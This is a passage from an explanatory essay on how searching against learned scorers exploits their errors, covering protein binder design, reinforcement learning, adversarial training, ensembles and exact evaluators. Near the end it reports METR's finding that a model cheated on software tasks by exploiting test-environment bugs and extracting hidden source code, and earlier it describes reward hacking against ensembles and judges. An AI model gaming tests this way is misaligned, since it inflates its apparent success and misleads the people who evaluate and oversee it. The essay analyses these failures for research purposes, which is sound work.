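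Hallucination uses such a predictor to search for sequences. In the version that Anishchenko and colleagues published in 2021, the search starts from a random sequence, makes random mutations and favours those that sharpen the predicted contacts between parts of the chain. This is very similar to the evolutionary search that produced the fooling images, so one might expect it to produce sequences that get confident predictions but don't fold.

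According to the review *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, 62 of the 129 designs tested (48 per cent) were soluble and showed the predicted kind of structure. The test for structure was circular dichroism, which measures roughly how much of a protein consists of coils and how much of sheets. This criterion is lenient because it can't confirm the whole shape, but the designs that the researchers crystallised closely matched their predictions.

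*Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (Wicky, Milles and colleagues, 2022) used hallucination to design assemblies of identical chains, specifying only the number of chains and their length. Crystal structures of seven designs differed from the predictions by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. Electron microscopy confirmed three more, all giant rings with up to 1,550 amino acids. These ten structures show how accurate a hallucinated design can be, but they don't show how often such designs succeed.

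It isn't clear why proteins turned out so much better than pictures. One possible reason is that a few distinctive features were enough to make a classifier confident that an image showed a baseball, whereas a confident structure prediction requires every part of the chain to have a definite position relative to the rest. Another is that a sequence can't change by tiny amounts, because each position must hold one of the 20 amino acids. That rules out the many small changes that fool image classifiers. However, a search over text, which has the same restriction, still found nonsense that a reward model rated highly.

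### Generated backbones

Many projects design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cancer cell. Older methods docked small proteins onto the target and adjusted them with a physics-based energy function. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* puts their success rates generally below 1 per cent, or even 0.01 per cent for some targets.

Learned models first improved these rates by selecting among designs. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* used AlphaFold2 or RoseTTAFold, a similar predictor, to check whether each sequence would fold and bind as intended. Keeping the designs that passed raised the success rate nearly tenfold. The method that generated the designs had not optimised them against these predictors.

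RFdiffusion also generates designs. It is a diffusion model that produces backbones, the three-dimensional course of a protein chain without its amino acids. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* describes how its developers trained it further on pairs of bound proteins, with some of the points of contact marked. A user can then mark "hotspots" on a new target, and the model generates a backbone that touches them. A second generator, ProteinMPNN, proposes amino acid sequences for the backbone, and AlphaFold2 typically screens the results, so even this approach ends with a mild search.

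A newer generator, Latent-X, produces the sequence and structure together. *Latent-X* (2025) reports testing 30 to 100 designs for each target and finding binders for every one. The share that bound was 10 to 64 per cent for small proteins, depending on the target, and 91 to 100 per cent for macrocycles, which are ring-shaped peptides.

### BindCraft as a test of the claim that search fails

BindCraft designs binders by searching through AlphaFold2. *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025) reports laboratory success rates of 10 to 100 per cent, depending on the target, so such a search does not always end at inputs the model is wrong about. On the podcast The Chain, Martin Pacesa recalled that seven of the first ten designs for a protein called PD-L1 bound to it, while his laboratory's previous best rate was about one in 1,000. With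 only ten designs, the true rate could plausibly be from 35 to 93 per cent, still far above one in 1,000.

BindCraft does more than search, however. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes its steps:

1. Starting from a random sequence, it uses gradients through AlphaFold2-multimer, a version trained on complexes of several proteins. The search raises the model's confidence in the predicted complex, along with the number of contacts between binder and target and other measures.
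2. It keeps the amino acids that touch the target and has a generator, usually a version of ProteinMPNN for soluble proteins, replace the others.
3. It runs the new sequence through the original AlphaFold2, which never saw complexes in training, and checks that the binder still attaches in nearly the same position.
4. It scores the designs with PyRosetta, which calculates energies from physics, and discards those with low confidence, too few contacts or no definite structure.

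The redesign in step 2 probably does the most to undo exploitation. If a sequence scores highly because of a coincidental pattern spread along the whole chain, that pattern is unlikely to survive when a generator replaces every amino acid that doesn't touch the target. The redesign also improves solubility, which the search did not directly optimise. But the amino acids that do touch the target, which matter most for binding, stay as the search left them.

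Step 3 can catch errors in those positions if the two versions of AlphaFold2 don't share them. The versions are closely related, so some errors will pass both. PyRosetta's errors should be more independent, because it calculates energies instead of using a neural network. These checks all run after the search, so the gradient-based search can't optimise against them directly.

BindCraft therefore disproves the claim that searching through a learned model must fail. Its success rates are for designs that went through all the later steps, so they don't show that the search would work without them. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* used BindCraft, without adjustments, to design peptides much shorter than the proteins it was made for. This produced strong binders for MDM2, a cancer-related protein, and for one site on another protein, WDR5. But none of the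 peptides for the PD-1/PD-L1 interface bound detectably, even though BindCraft had earlier succeeded in designing larger binders for PD-L1.

### Which comparisons are fair?

The table collects the laboratory results. The last row comes from Anthropic, which had its Claude models research targets, run open-source design programs and choose 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made and measured every design.

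| Method | Approach | Designs tested | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, 2021 | Search | 129 | Soluble, with the predicted kind of structure | 48% |
| BindCraft, first test on PD-L1 | Search, redesign and filters | 10 | Binding | 70% |
| BindCraft, all targets | Search, redesign and filters | – | Binding | 10–100% per target |
| Latent-X, small proteins | Generator | 30–100 per target | Binding | 10–64% per target |
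| Latent-X, macrocycles | Generator | 30–100 per target | Binding | 91–100% per target |
| Claude with open-source programs | Mixed | 1,320 | Binding | 27% |

These rates don't show which method works better. Some measure correct folding and others measure binding, and some targets are much harder to bind than others. Laboratories also differ in how strongly a design must attach to count as binding. Most of the figures come from the methods' own developers. A rate per tested design also excludes the candidates a program discarded beforehand, so it measures the filters as well as the generator or search.

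In Anthropic's results, Claude ranked the designs for each target, and 49 per cent of those it ranked first bound, compared with 27 per cent of all designs. The scores behind the ranking were therefore still informative for the highest-ranked designs, where over-optimisation would have made them misleading.

Comparisons on the same targets are fairer, but they have often judged designs by computer rather than in the laboratory. *AlphaDesign* also searches through AlphaFold. By the usual computational criteria, 39.1 per cent of its binders with 50 amino acids succeeded, and it beat RFdiffusion on all but one target. However, those criteria are based on AlphaFold's predictions, so they favour designs found by searching through AlphaFold. Under stricter criteria, AlphaDesign's success rate fell to 6 per cent.

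*Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, which introduces a generator called Genie 3, states that hallucination methods have so far outperformed generators at designing binders, although they need more computing. It mentions the hypothesis that part of this lead arises because hallucination optimises designs against AlphaFold, the same predictor that later filters them. That could explain why more hallucinated designs pass the filter, but it can't by itself explain why they bind in laboratory tests, which don't use AlphaFold.

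*Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* came closer to a direct laboratory comparison by using both RFdiffusion and BindCraft to design binders for BCMA, a protein on the surface of myeloma cells. But RFdiffusion received hotspots and BindCraft did not, and the researchers ranked the two sets of designs by different AlphaFold scores. Either of these choices, rather than generating versus searching, could explain a difference in binding.

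## What is lost by staying close to the training distribution?

A limit on how much more likely any output can become protects against rare disasters, but it applies equally to rare successes. If no output may become more than k times as likely as under the base distribution p₀, the chance of producing something from a set E of excellent outputs is at most

π(E) ≤ k p₀(E)

Suppose one in a million essays from a language model is excellent. With k = 100, at most one in 10,000 selected essays will be excellent, even if the scorer never makes a mistake.

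The number of samples needed also rises steeply with quality. If quality is normally distributed, finding an output at least four standard deviations above average takes about 32,000 samples. Five standard deviations take 3.5 million, and six take a billion. High quality is even harder to reach in long outputs. If each sentence in a 50-sentence essay independently has a one in four chance of being first-rate, the chance that all of them are is about 1 in 10³⁰, even though no single sentence is unusual. Selecting one sentence at a time would easily produce such an essay, but would give up the limit on how far the essay as a whole can depart from the training distribution.

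### Essays and unseen faces

Writers on AI safety disagree about how much this matters. Sceptics of generators argue that someone who wants an excellent essay has little use for a typical one, so they need a scorer that stays accurate for the very best essays. Defenders reply that a scorer doesn't contain enough information to write an essay, just as a face classifier doesn't contain enough to draw a realistic face. They would sample from the distribution of good essays, which requires both a generator and a scorer.

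The sceptics accept that this works for faces, because faces are common in ordinary training data. But suppose someone trained a diffusion model on pictures of everything except faces, then guided it with a face classifier. The sceptics predict that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get, and that most results would look nightmarish. They think ambitious plans pose the same problem, because such plans have to differ from anything people have done before.

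### Navigation with missing data

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with movement instead of pictures. An agent had to travel between two rooms joined by a door. The researchers trained six methods on recorded movements. Five learned a policy, one of them (GCBC) by plain imitation. The sixth, PLDM, learned a world model and used MPPI to search it for a plan.

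With plentiful, varied data, the planner did worst, reaching the goal 79.6 per cent of the time, compared with 86.0 per cent for imitation and between 89.3 and 100 per cent for the other policies. When the data contained no trajectory through the door, the planner fell to 34.4 per cent, imitation to 8.4 per cent and three other policies to between 14.7 and 26.3 per cent. But a policy called HILP still succeeded every time. It had learned to move in any direction through a space where distance reflects the number of steps between two states, and this ability carried over to the door. The sceptics' prediction therefore held for most of these methods, but a policy can sometimes perform a behaviour without having seen examples of it.

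The planner's advantage was clearest in unfamiliar mazes. All six methods could learn to solve a single fixed maze, but after training on random movements in 5 to 40 mazes, only the planner reliably solved new ones, even when it had trained on just five. The right direction to take varies between mazes, but the agent moves and bumps into walls the same way in all of them, so planning can combine familiar small movements into an unfamiliar route.

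Planning was the only method that stayed competitive in every kind of test across 23 datasets of varying size and quality, but it was about 100 times slower than the policies. All the tasks were simple navigation, and a planner in a more complicated world has more opportunities to exploit its model's errors.

### Chess without search

In chess, a learned policy can become very strong because a chess engine that uses search can supply almost unlimited training data. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games. The engine Stockfish had scored the possible moves, giving about 15 billion examples. The network played the move with the highest predicted score, without looking any moves ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. The researchers described this as grandmaster level.

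The network still couldn't reproduce Stockfish's play perfectly, and its skill came from searches Stockfish had already run. Training this way works well when a search engine can label millions of positions, but a network that imitates human players has no such source of better moves.

### Can reinforcement learning go beyond its base model?

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They usually measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

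pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but worse with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read a base model's reasoning on 25 problems that it solved less than 5 per cent of the time, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

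*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) reports that many of these crossovers are statistically weak. Of nine published models tested under common length limits, only one showed both an early lead over its base model and a later loss to it, and that narrow result did not survive a correction for multiple tests. Length limits also distort the comparison. One base model reached an 8,000-token limit in 30.6 per cent of its answers, compared with 12.2 per cent for a trained version. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two small models fell behind their base after somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, but two larger ones showed no clear loss.

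Yang traced the real losses to a small minority of problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Training improved average performance on hard problems, but on 2 to 3 per cent of the problems that the base could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Even a perfect checker can't prevent this, because the loss comes from the model concentrating on too few kinds of answer. In Yang's own training runs, all four models trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

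Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the hardest problems often teach a model nothing. A common training method samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives attempt i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of rewards + ε)

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero. With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts produces a useful signal less than 1 per cent of the time.

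In Cai and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average. They then added three rounds in which a teacher supplied solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability before reinforcement learning continued. With this small amount of outside help, pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base model's.

### Learning new combinations

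In other experiments, reinforcement learning took models well beyond what the base model could practically produce. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model on an artificial language in which rules replace strings of letters with single letters. The task was to reduce a long string to one letter, and on the harder problems the ordinary step-by-step solution didn't fit within the length limit. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

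The model learned valid shortcuts that let it solve harder problems. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model could learn to turn "bae" straight into "a". It found these shortcuts by training on many easier problems, where some attempts succeeded. Training an existing language model to simplify logical circuits produced a similar result.

The evidence from agents that use tools is weaker. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 questions where the result of one web-style search determines what to look up next. With 64 attempts per question, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved five questions that the base model had missed and failed one that the base model had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 per cent of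 the time. Training the model to imitate expert solutions to the same training problems gained three questions and lost seven.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests that the results conflict because the base models started with different abilities. If a base model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more common. If it has only the component skills, reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them, but only if training sometimes samples a complete solution. In Qu's small synthetic tests, models that had mastered every component could still fail to improve because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples that combined the components was enough for reinforcement learning to produce large gains.

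This explanation fits most of the evidence, including Cai and colleagues' success with a few teacher solutions. It also suggests that whether a solution counts as "new" depends partly on the number of samples. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so a solution that is absent from 1,024 samples may appear in a billion. Making that solution common is a real gain for anyone who can't draw that many.

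### Many mild rounds of selection

Another way to reach rare outputs is to select good ones, retrain the generator on them and repeat. Each round can stay close to the previous generator while the whole series moves far from the original. Suppose a developer trains with a KL penalty of strength b and uses each new policy as the base for the next round. After t rounds of perfect training, the policy is

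π_t(x) = p₀(x) exp(t r(x)/b) / Z_t

where r(x) is the reward and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ten rounds with b = 1 therefore have the same effect as one round with b = 0.1, which in the earlier example was enough to make an occasional action almost certain.

Repeatedly retraining a generator on the top tenth of its outputs works in the same way. Six rounds select the top millionth of the original distribution, but each round needs only ten samples for every one it keeps. With perfect retraining, the generator would still produce only outputs that the original could have produced. Real networks also generalise from their examples, so defenders of generators expect repeated retraining to lead to novel plans.

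The scorer's errors build up in the same way. Suppose a policy stores its last 10,000 episodes and learns to imitate the 5 per cent with the highest rewards. In one episode, it cheats by chance and gets an enormous reward. Some writers on AI safety argue that the policy won't suddenly start cheating, because 499 of the 500 episodes it imitates are honest. Others think a single enormous reward could change the network's prediction of what a top episode looks like, so that it starts cheating at once. The first view seems right for a network that fits its data accurately, since it is trained to reproduce past episodes, not to find the highest reward. But it is hard to be sure how a real network will generalise from one extreme example.

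Even gradual change can be quick. If each round replaces all 10,000 episodes and cheating always gets the highest rewards, the share of episodes that contain cheating rises from 0.01 per cent to 0.2, 4, 80 and then 100 per cent. The developers would have perhaps two rounds to notice.

Retraining on successes can preserve mistakes even when the final answer is checked exactly. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with retraining on the model's own correct solutions. Retraining improved faster at first but then levelled off, because many solutions reached the right answer through invalid steps and the model learned to copy those steps. Reinforcement learning also learns from the failures. Suppose an invalid step appears in two of four successful attempts and nine of twelve failed ones. Retraining on the successes still teaches the model to take that step half the time,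 whereas reinforcement learning makes the step less likely because it is more common in failures than in successes.

### Growing a generator outwards

Selecting for novelty can extend a generator further than selecting its typical successes. Lee, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery*, start with a generator of molecules or proteins and a verifier, which accepts or rejects each design. Their method, ActFlow, aims to enlarge the generable set, meaning all the designs x whose probability density p(x) is at least some small threshold τ. It repeats four steps:

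1. Estimate σ(x), the uncertainty about the verifier's verdict on a new design x. This is high when the generator's internal features for x are unlike those of designs already tested.
2. Draw designs from a distribution q that maximises the average of σ(x) minus β × KL(q‖p), where p is the current generator. As with other KL penalties, the best q is proportional to p(x) exp(σ(x)/β).
3. Run the verifier on these designs.
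4. Retrain the generator on the accepted designs. (Some versions also train it away from the rejected ones.)

The KL penalty keeps each round near designs the generator already produces, but the generator moves outwards. The table shows how many distinct clusters of valid designs each method produced, averaged over several runs.

| Designs | Original generator | Retrained on all its output | Retrained on accepted output | ActFlow |
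|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules | 35.9 | 44.7 | 89.3 | 144.3 |
| Therapeutic peptides | 44.3 | 0 | 59.7 | 358.3 |
| Protein sequences | 66.5 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 102.8 |

Retraining on unchecked output worked very badly for peptides, where one misplaced token can make a design invalid. Retraining on accepted output made the protein generator more accurate but less varied, because ordinary sampling mostly draws common designs. ActFlow found more varied designs but was less accurate. Its peptides were valid 41.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent after retraining on accepted output and 39.3 per cent for the original generator.

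Lee and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, ActFlow eventually covers every valid design that can be reached from the original ones through a chain of small, valid steps. The proof gives no guarantee for valid designs that no such chain reaches. A generator trained on pictures without faces would have a similar problem if the verifier accepted only faces. Unless it sometimes produced a face by accident, it would have no accepted picture to learn from, just as a language model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail.

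A valid molecule also isn't necessarily useful, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether this kind of exploration will lead to discoveries. Another risk is that ActFlow is built to generate designs unlike those already tested. If the verifier is a learned model, it may be least accurate on these designs, and the generator will then train on its errors.

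## When can a model be searched against safely?

Direct generation and constrained policies keep outputs away from a scorer's errors without fixing them. Developers can instead keep the search and try to repair the scorer. They have tried training scorers on attacks, combining several scorers, and retraining a scorer on whatever the search finds. For some tasks, they can also replace the learned scorer with an exact check, such as a program that verifies a proof.

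### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters θ to lower its average loss on pictures x with correct labels c. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that a small change to each picture can cause:

min_θ E_{(x,c)∼p} [ max_{δ∈Δ} L_θ(x + δ, c) ]

Δ is the set of allowed changes δ, such as all those that alter each pixel value by at most 4/255. The inner maximisation attacks the current classifier, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to withstand the attack. The classifier keeps changing, so training has to repeat the attack at every update.

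For a linear scorer, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst change shifts the score in proportion to the total size of the weights, so adversarial training favours a small total. In the earlier example, cutting the total from about 1,505 to 100 would reduce the shift in the log-odds from 5.9 to 0.4. A neural network has no such formula, so training approximates the worst change with a few steps of gradient ascent. The classifier then learns to withstand the changes that this attack finds, which may not include the worst ones.

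Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) showed in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* that searching against a robust classifier can produce recognisable pictures. They trained a standard network on attacks that could move a picture a distance of up to 3 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values). To make a picture of a given class, they drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of that class. They then took 60 gradient steps to raise the score for the class, staying within a distance of 40 from the starting image.

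The results were varied and recognisable, although the classifier correctly classified only 45 per cent of ordinary photographs. AlexNet correctly classified about 57 per cent, yet the searches against it had mostly produced unrecognisable pictures.

Gradient ascent on a classifier can work, but much depends on what the classifier has learned to respond to. An ordinary classifier can use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial training makes the faint patterns unreliable. *MAGIC* (2022) describes two rival explanations for why this helps. One is that the classifier learns higher-level features, and the other is that its gradients stay closer to the directions in which real pictures vary.

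Some over-optimisation remained. The pictures had an Inception score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, but their FID was much worse (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues point out that pictures made by attacking one classifier often fool others, and the Inception score comes from a classifier. Despite being robust to small changes, a classifier they trained to tell horses from zebras apparently associated horses with blue sky, so raising the "horse" score of a zebra picture did not produce a convincing horse.

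### How robust are current classifiers?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking, with ordinary ones. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly after a standard set of four attacks. This figure is an upper limit because a better attack might fool the model more often. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset.

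| Dataset | Largest change to a pixel value | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, changes that are hard to see still make the best model fail on about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right. Robust models lose less ordinary accuracy than a comparison with the best ordinary classifiers suggests, because those classifiers often have different designs. The 30 robust ImageNet models lost an average of 8.5 percentage points compared with ordinary models of the same design. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so unranked models may do better.

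These figures describe small changes to real photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examined searches that start from random noise and continue until the classifier is 90 per cent confident. For a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 71 per cent, the search produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, but the images for the other classes still looked like noise. For a network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, no class was recognisable.

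Salvatore and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions such pictures vary in. Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class vary in about ten. The pictures that an ordinary network confidently assigned to a class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, and those for the most robust networks still varied in about 250. They argue that adversarial inputs exist because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any picture. Across 18 networks, those whose pictures varied in fewer directions were more robust, as this explanation predicts. But the estimate comes from pictures that began as random noise, so it may partly reflect how far the search had to move them.

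Santurkar and colleagues' search probably did better because it began with roughly the right colours and layout. But starting from realistic pictures is not enough to make a robust classifier reliable. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search of BigGAN's latent space to find pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. One classifier might be confident that a picture showed a lion, and the other that it showed a race car. Ten people then chose between the two classes for each of 1,008 pictures.

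The four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time, whereas the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85 per cent of the time. The design made an average of 50 per cent inevitable, because when two classifiers disagree, only one can match a given person. It did not guarantee that all four would do equally badly. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which the search had not targeted, are more informative. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. The more robust of these 17 classifiers were no closer to human judgement.

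Adversarial training controls a model's errors only near its training examples. Any protection further away depends on how the model generalises. The same limit applies to the adversarially trained world models that made gradient-based planning competitive with CEM.

### Ensembles and shared errors

Several scorers are harder to fool than one if they make different mistakes. A search can maximise their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of their disagreement. The last option, an uncertainty penalty, treats disagreement as a sign that an output is far from the scorers' training data.

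Averaging scorers helps less when they share more of their error. In the earlier example, quality and error were both standard normal, so half of a high score was quality on average. Averaging five scorers with independent errors of that size cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.2, which raises the share that is quality to 83 per cent. But if half of each scorer's error variance comes from a mistake all five share, the error variance of the average is 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and only 62.5 per cent is quality. Adding more scorers could never raise that above 67 per cent. An uncertainty penalty doesn't remove the shared mistake either, because the mistake shifts all the scores equally and creates no disagreement.

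Language model developers often build the members of an ensemble from the same pretrained model, so the members are likely to share mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) identified five ways of gaining reward that ensembles failed to prevent because every member rewarded them. In one case, outputs doubled in length. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews evidence that members pretrained from different random starting points withstand optimisation better than members that differ only in their later training. Even these share some errors, and in an earlier experiment it describes, disagreement among an ensemble's members was only weakly related to the ensemble's actual error.

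Using different models as judges can fail in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, with a reward based on several models' judgements of its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it declined while the reward kept rising. The language model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even when the solution was wrong.

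Ensembles can still help, and one improved CEM's plans on Wall. But they mainly remove errors that only one member makes, so as a search gets stronger, the errors it exploits are increasingly those the members share.

### Retraining the scorer on what the search finds

Another repair is to run the search, get true labels for its results, and train the scorer on them. (Conservative objective models do without these labels and lower their predictions for whatever the search finds.) In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of searching, labelling and training with small language models. In each round, they had the current policy write two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model pick the better one. They then trained a 70-million-parameter proxy on these choices and optimised a policy against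 it by reinforcement learning.

In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at such distances, and the proxy and gold scores were much closer. Training each proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because this provided more data. But proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 labels also did much better than the first proxy. Labels on outputs found by search are therefore more useful than the same number of labels on ordinary outputs.

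The gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Starting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice, whereas a policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better proxy. Averaging the proxies from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, although combining them worked better when the proxies were larger.

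Retraining needs fresh true labels in every round. A gold model supplies them with little effort, but a laboratory may take weeks to measure a batch of proteins. The person or instrument providing the labels also has to detect the error. If a false but persuasive answer convinces the human judges, their labels will train the scorer to reward more answers like it.

### Exact evaluators

A proof checker checks that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. A compiler checks whether a program obeys the rules of its language, and a clock measures how long the program takes to run. None of these tools was trained on examples, so unfamiliar candidates pose no special difficulty.

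Measured run time is exact apart from noise. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally fast and the timing errors have a standard deviation of 1 per cent. The program with the shortest measured time will seem about 3.2 per cent faster than it is, which is the optimiser's curse again. Timing that program a second time corrects this, because the new error is independent of the selection. Rating an output again with a learned scorer usually doesn't help, because the scorer gives the same input the same wrong score.

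AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, shows how productive a strong search can be with such evaluators. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs, each representing a possible solution. A language model modifies some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using the system on software for computing with encrypted data. There, it compiled and scored each new program and returned only the highest-ranked correct ones to the population.

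This search has found new mathematical constructions, and *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication as other uses. AlphaEvolve also benefits from a generator, since the language model proposes plausible programs instead of random strings. But the programs can become very different from anything the language model would have written at first, because each generation builds on the last and the evaluator removes the failures.

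### What an exact check leaves out

People still have to choose what to check, and this can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering the hidden constraints they needed to steer it towards valid solutions. Similarly, if a theorem given to a proof checker has assumptions that accidentally contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and a search may find a valid proof of something worthless.

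A test suite checks a program on particular inputs, so a program can pass by handling only those. It may also gain access to the tests' contents. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. METR used software tasks and defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

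The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR's usual method gives the lowest of the three figures, but METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model behaved the same way in each case. Even perfectly accurate automatic scoring of which submissions passed could not settle which figure to use, because passing was only a proxy for doing the task as intended. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it notes that prompts and task instructions can also affect the rate.

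### When search is the better choice

Search is most useful when ordinary outputs aren't good enough and someone can test the top-scoring candidates before relying on them. Suppose nine in ten of the candidates a search returns score well only because of the scorer's errors, but a reliable test catches them all. Testing 22 candidates then gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one good one, and the scorer's errors lead only to some wasted tests. Protein design often works like this, since a protein that fails to bind in the laboratory does little harm.

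The more the search exploits the scorer, the better the final test has to be. If the test passes one exploit in 100, about 8 per cent of the candidates it accepts in this example are bad. But if 999 in 1,000 candidates are exploits, the same test accepts ten bad candidates for every good one. The test must also be isolated from the candidates. For example, a program being tested shouldn't be able to read the expected answers or change its own score.

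A robot that must commit to a whole plan can't discard failures afterwards, and neither can anyone who can test an action only by carrying it out. Search can still be reasonable in these cases if the scorer has stayed accurate on the results of equally strong searches, when checked against true labels it was not trained on. Without such evidence, the search should stay close to known behaviour.

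## Do AI agents need evaluators that withstand their own search?

An AI agent, such as a program that runs an online shop, chooses actions to achieve a goal. If it searches for the plan that a learned scorer rates highest, it may find one the scorer overrates. Since 2022, writers on AI safety have disagreed about whether capable agents have to search this way. Much of the disagreement grew out of a comparison between human values and human faces.

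### Faces and values

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, examined the argument that advanced AI will probably be disastrous. One step in that argument is that human values are fragile, so an AI that lacked one component of them might create a future people would find worthless. The usual example is an AI that values everything people value except variety, and so might repeat one perfect moment forever.

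Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose no longer looks typical, yet networks that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. She showed eight unselected pictures from a website that generates faces, and all of them looked normal, though she had once seen a face made of neon green goo. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, just as a person listing human values might forget boredom, but a network that learns from many examples makes other kinds of mistakes. She acknowledged that learning from a limited number of examples leaves some error, and that training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the right goals.

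Small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. Let U(s) be the true value of a state of the world s, and let Û(s) be the learned estimate, which is never wrong by more than ε. If s⋆ is the best state and ŝ is the one with the highest estimate, then

U(ŝ) ≥ Û(ŝ) − ε ≥ Û(s⋆) − ε ≥ U(s⋆) − 2ε

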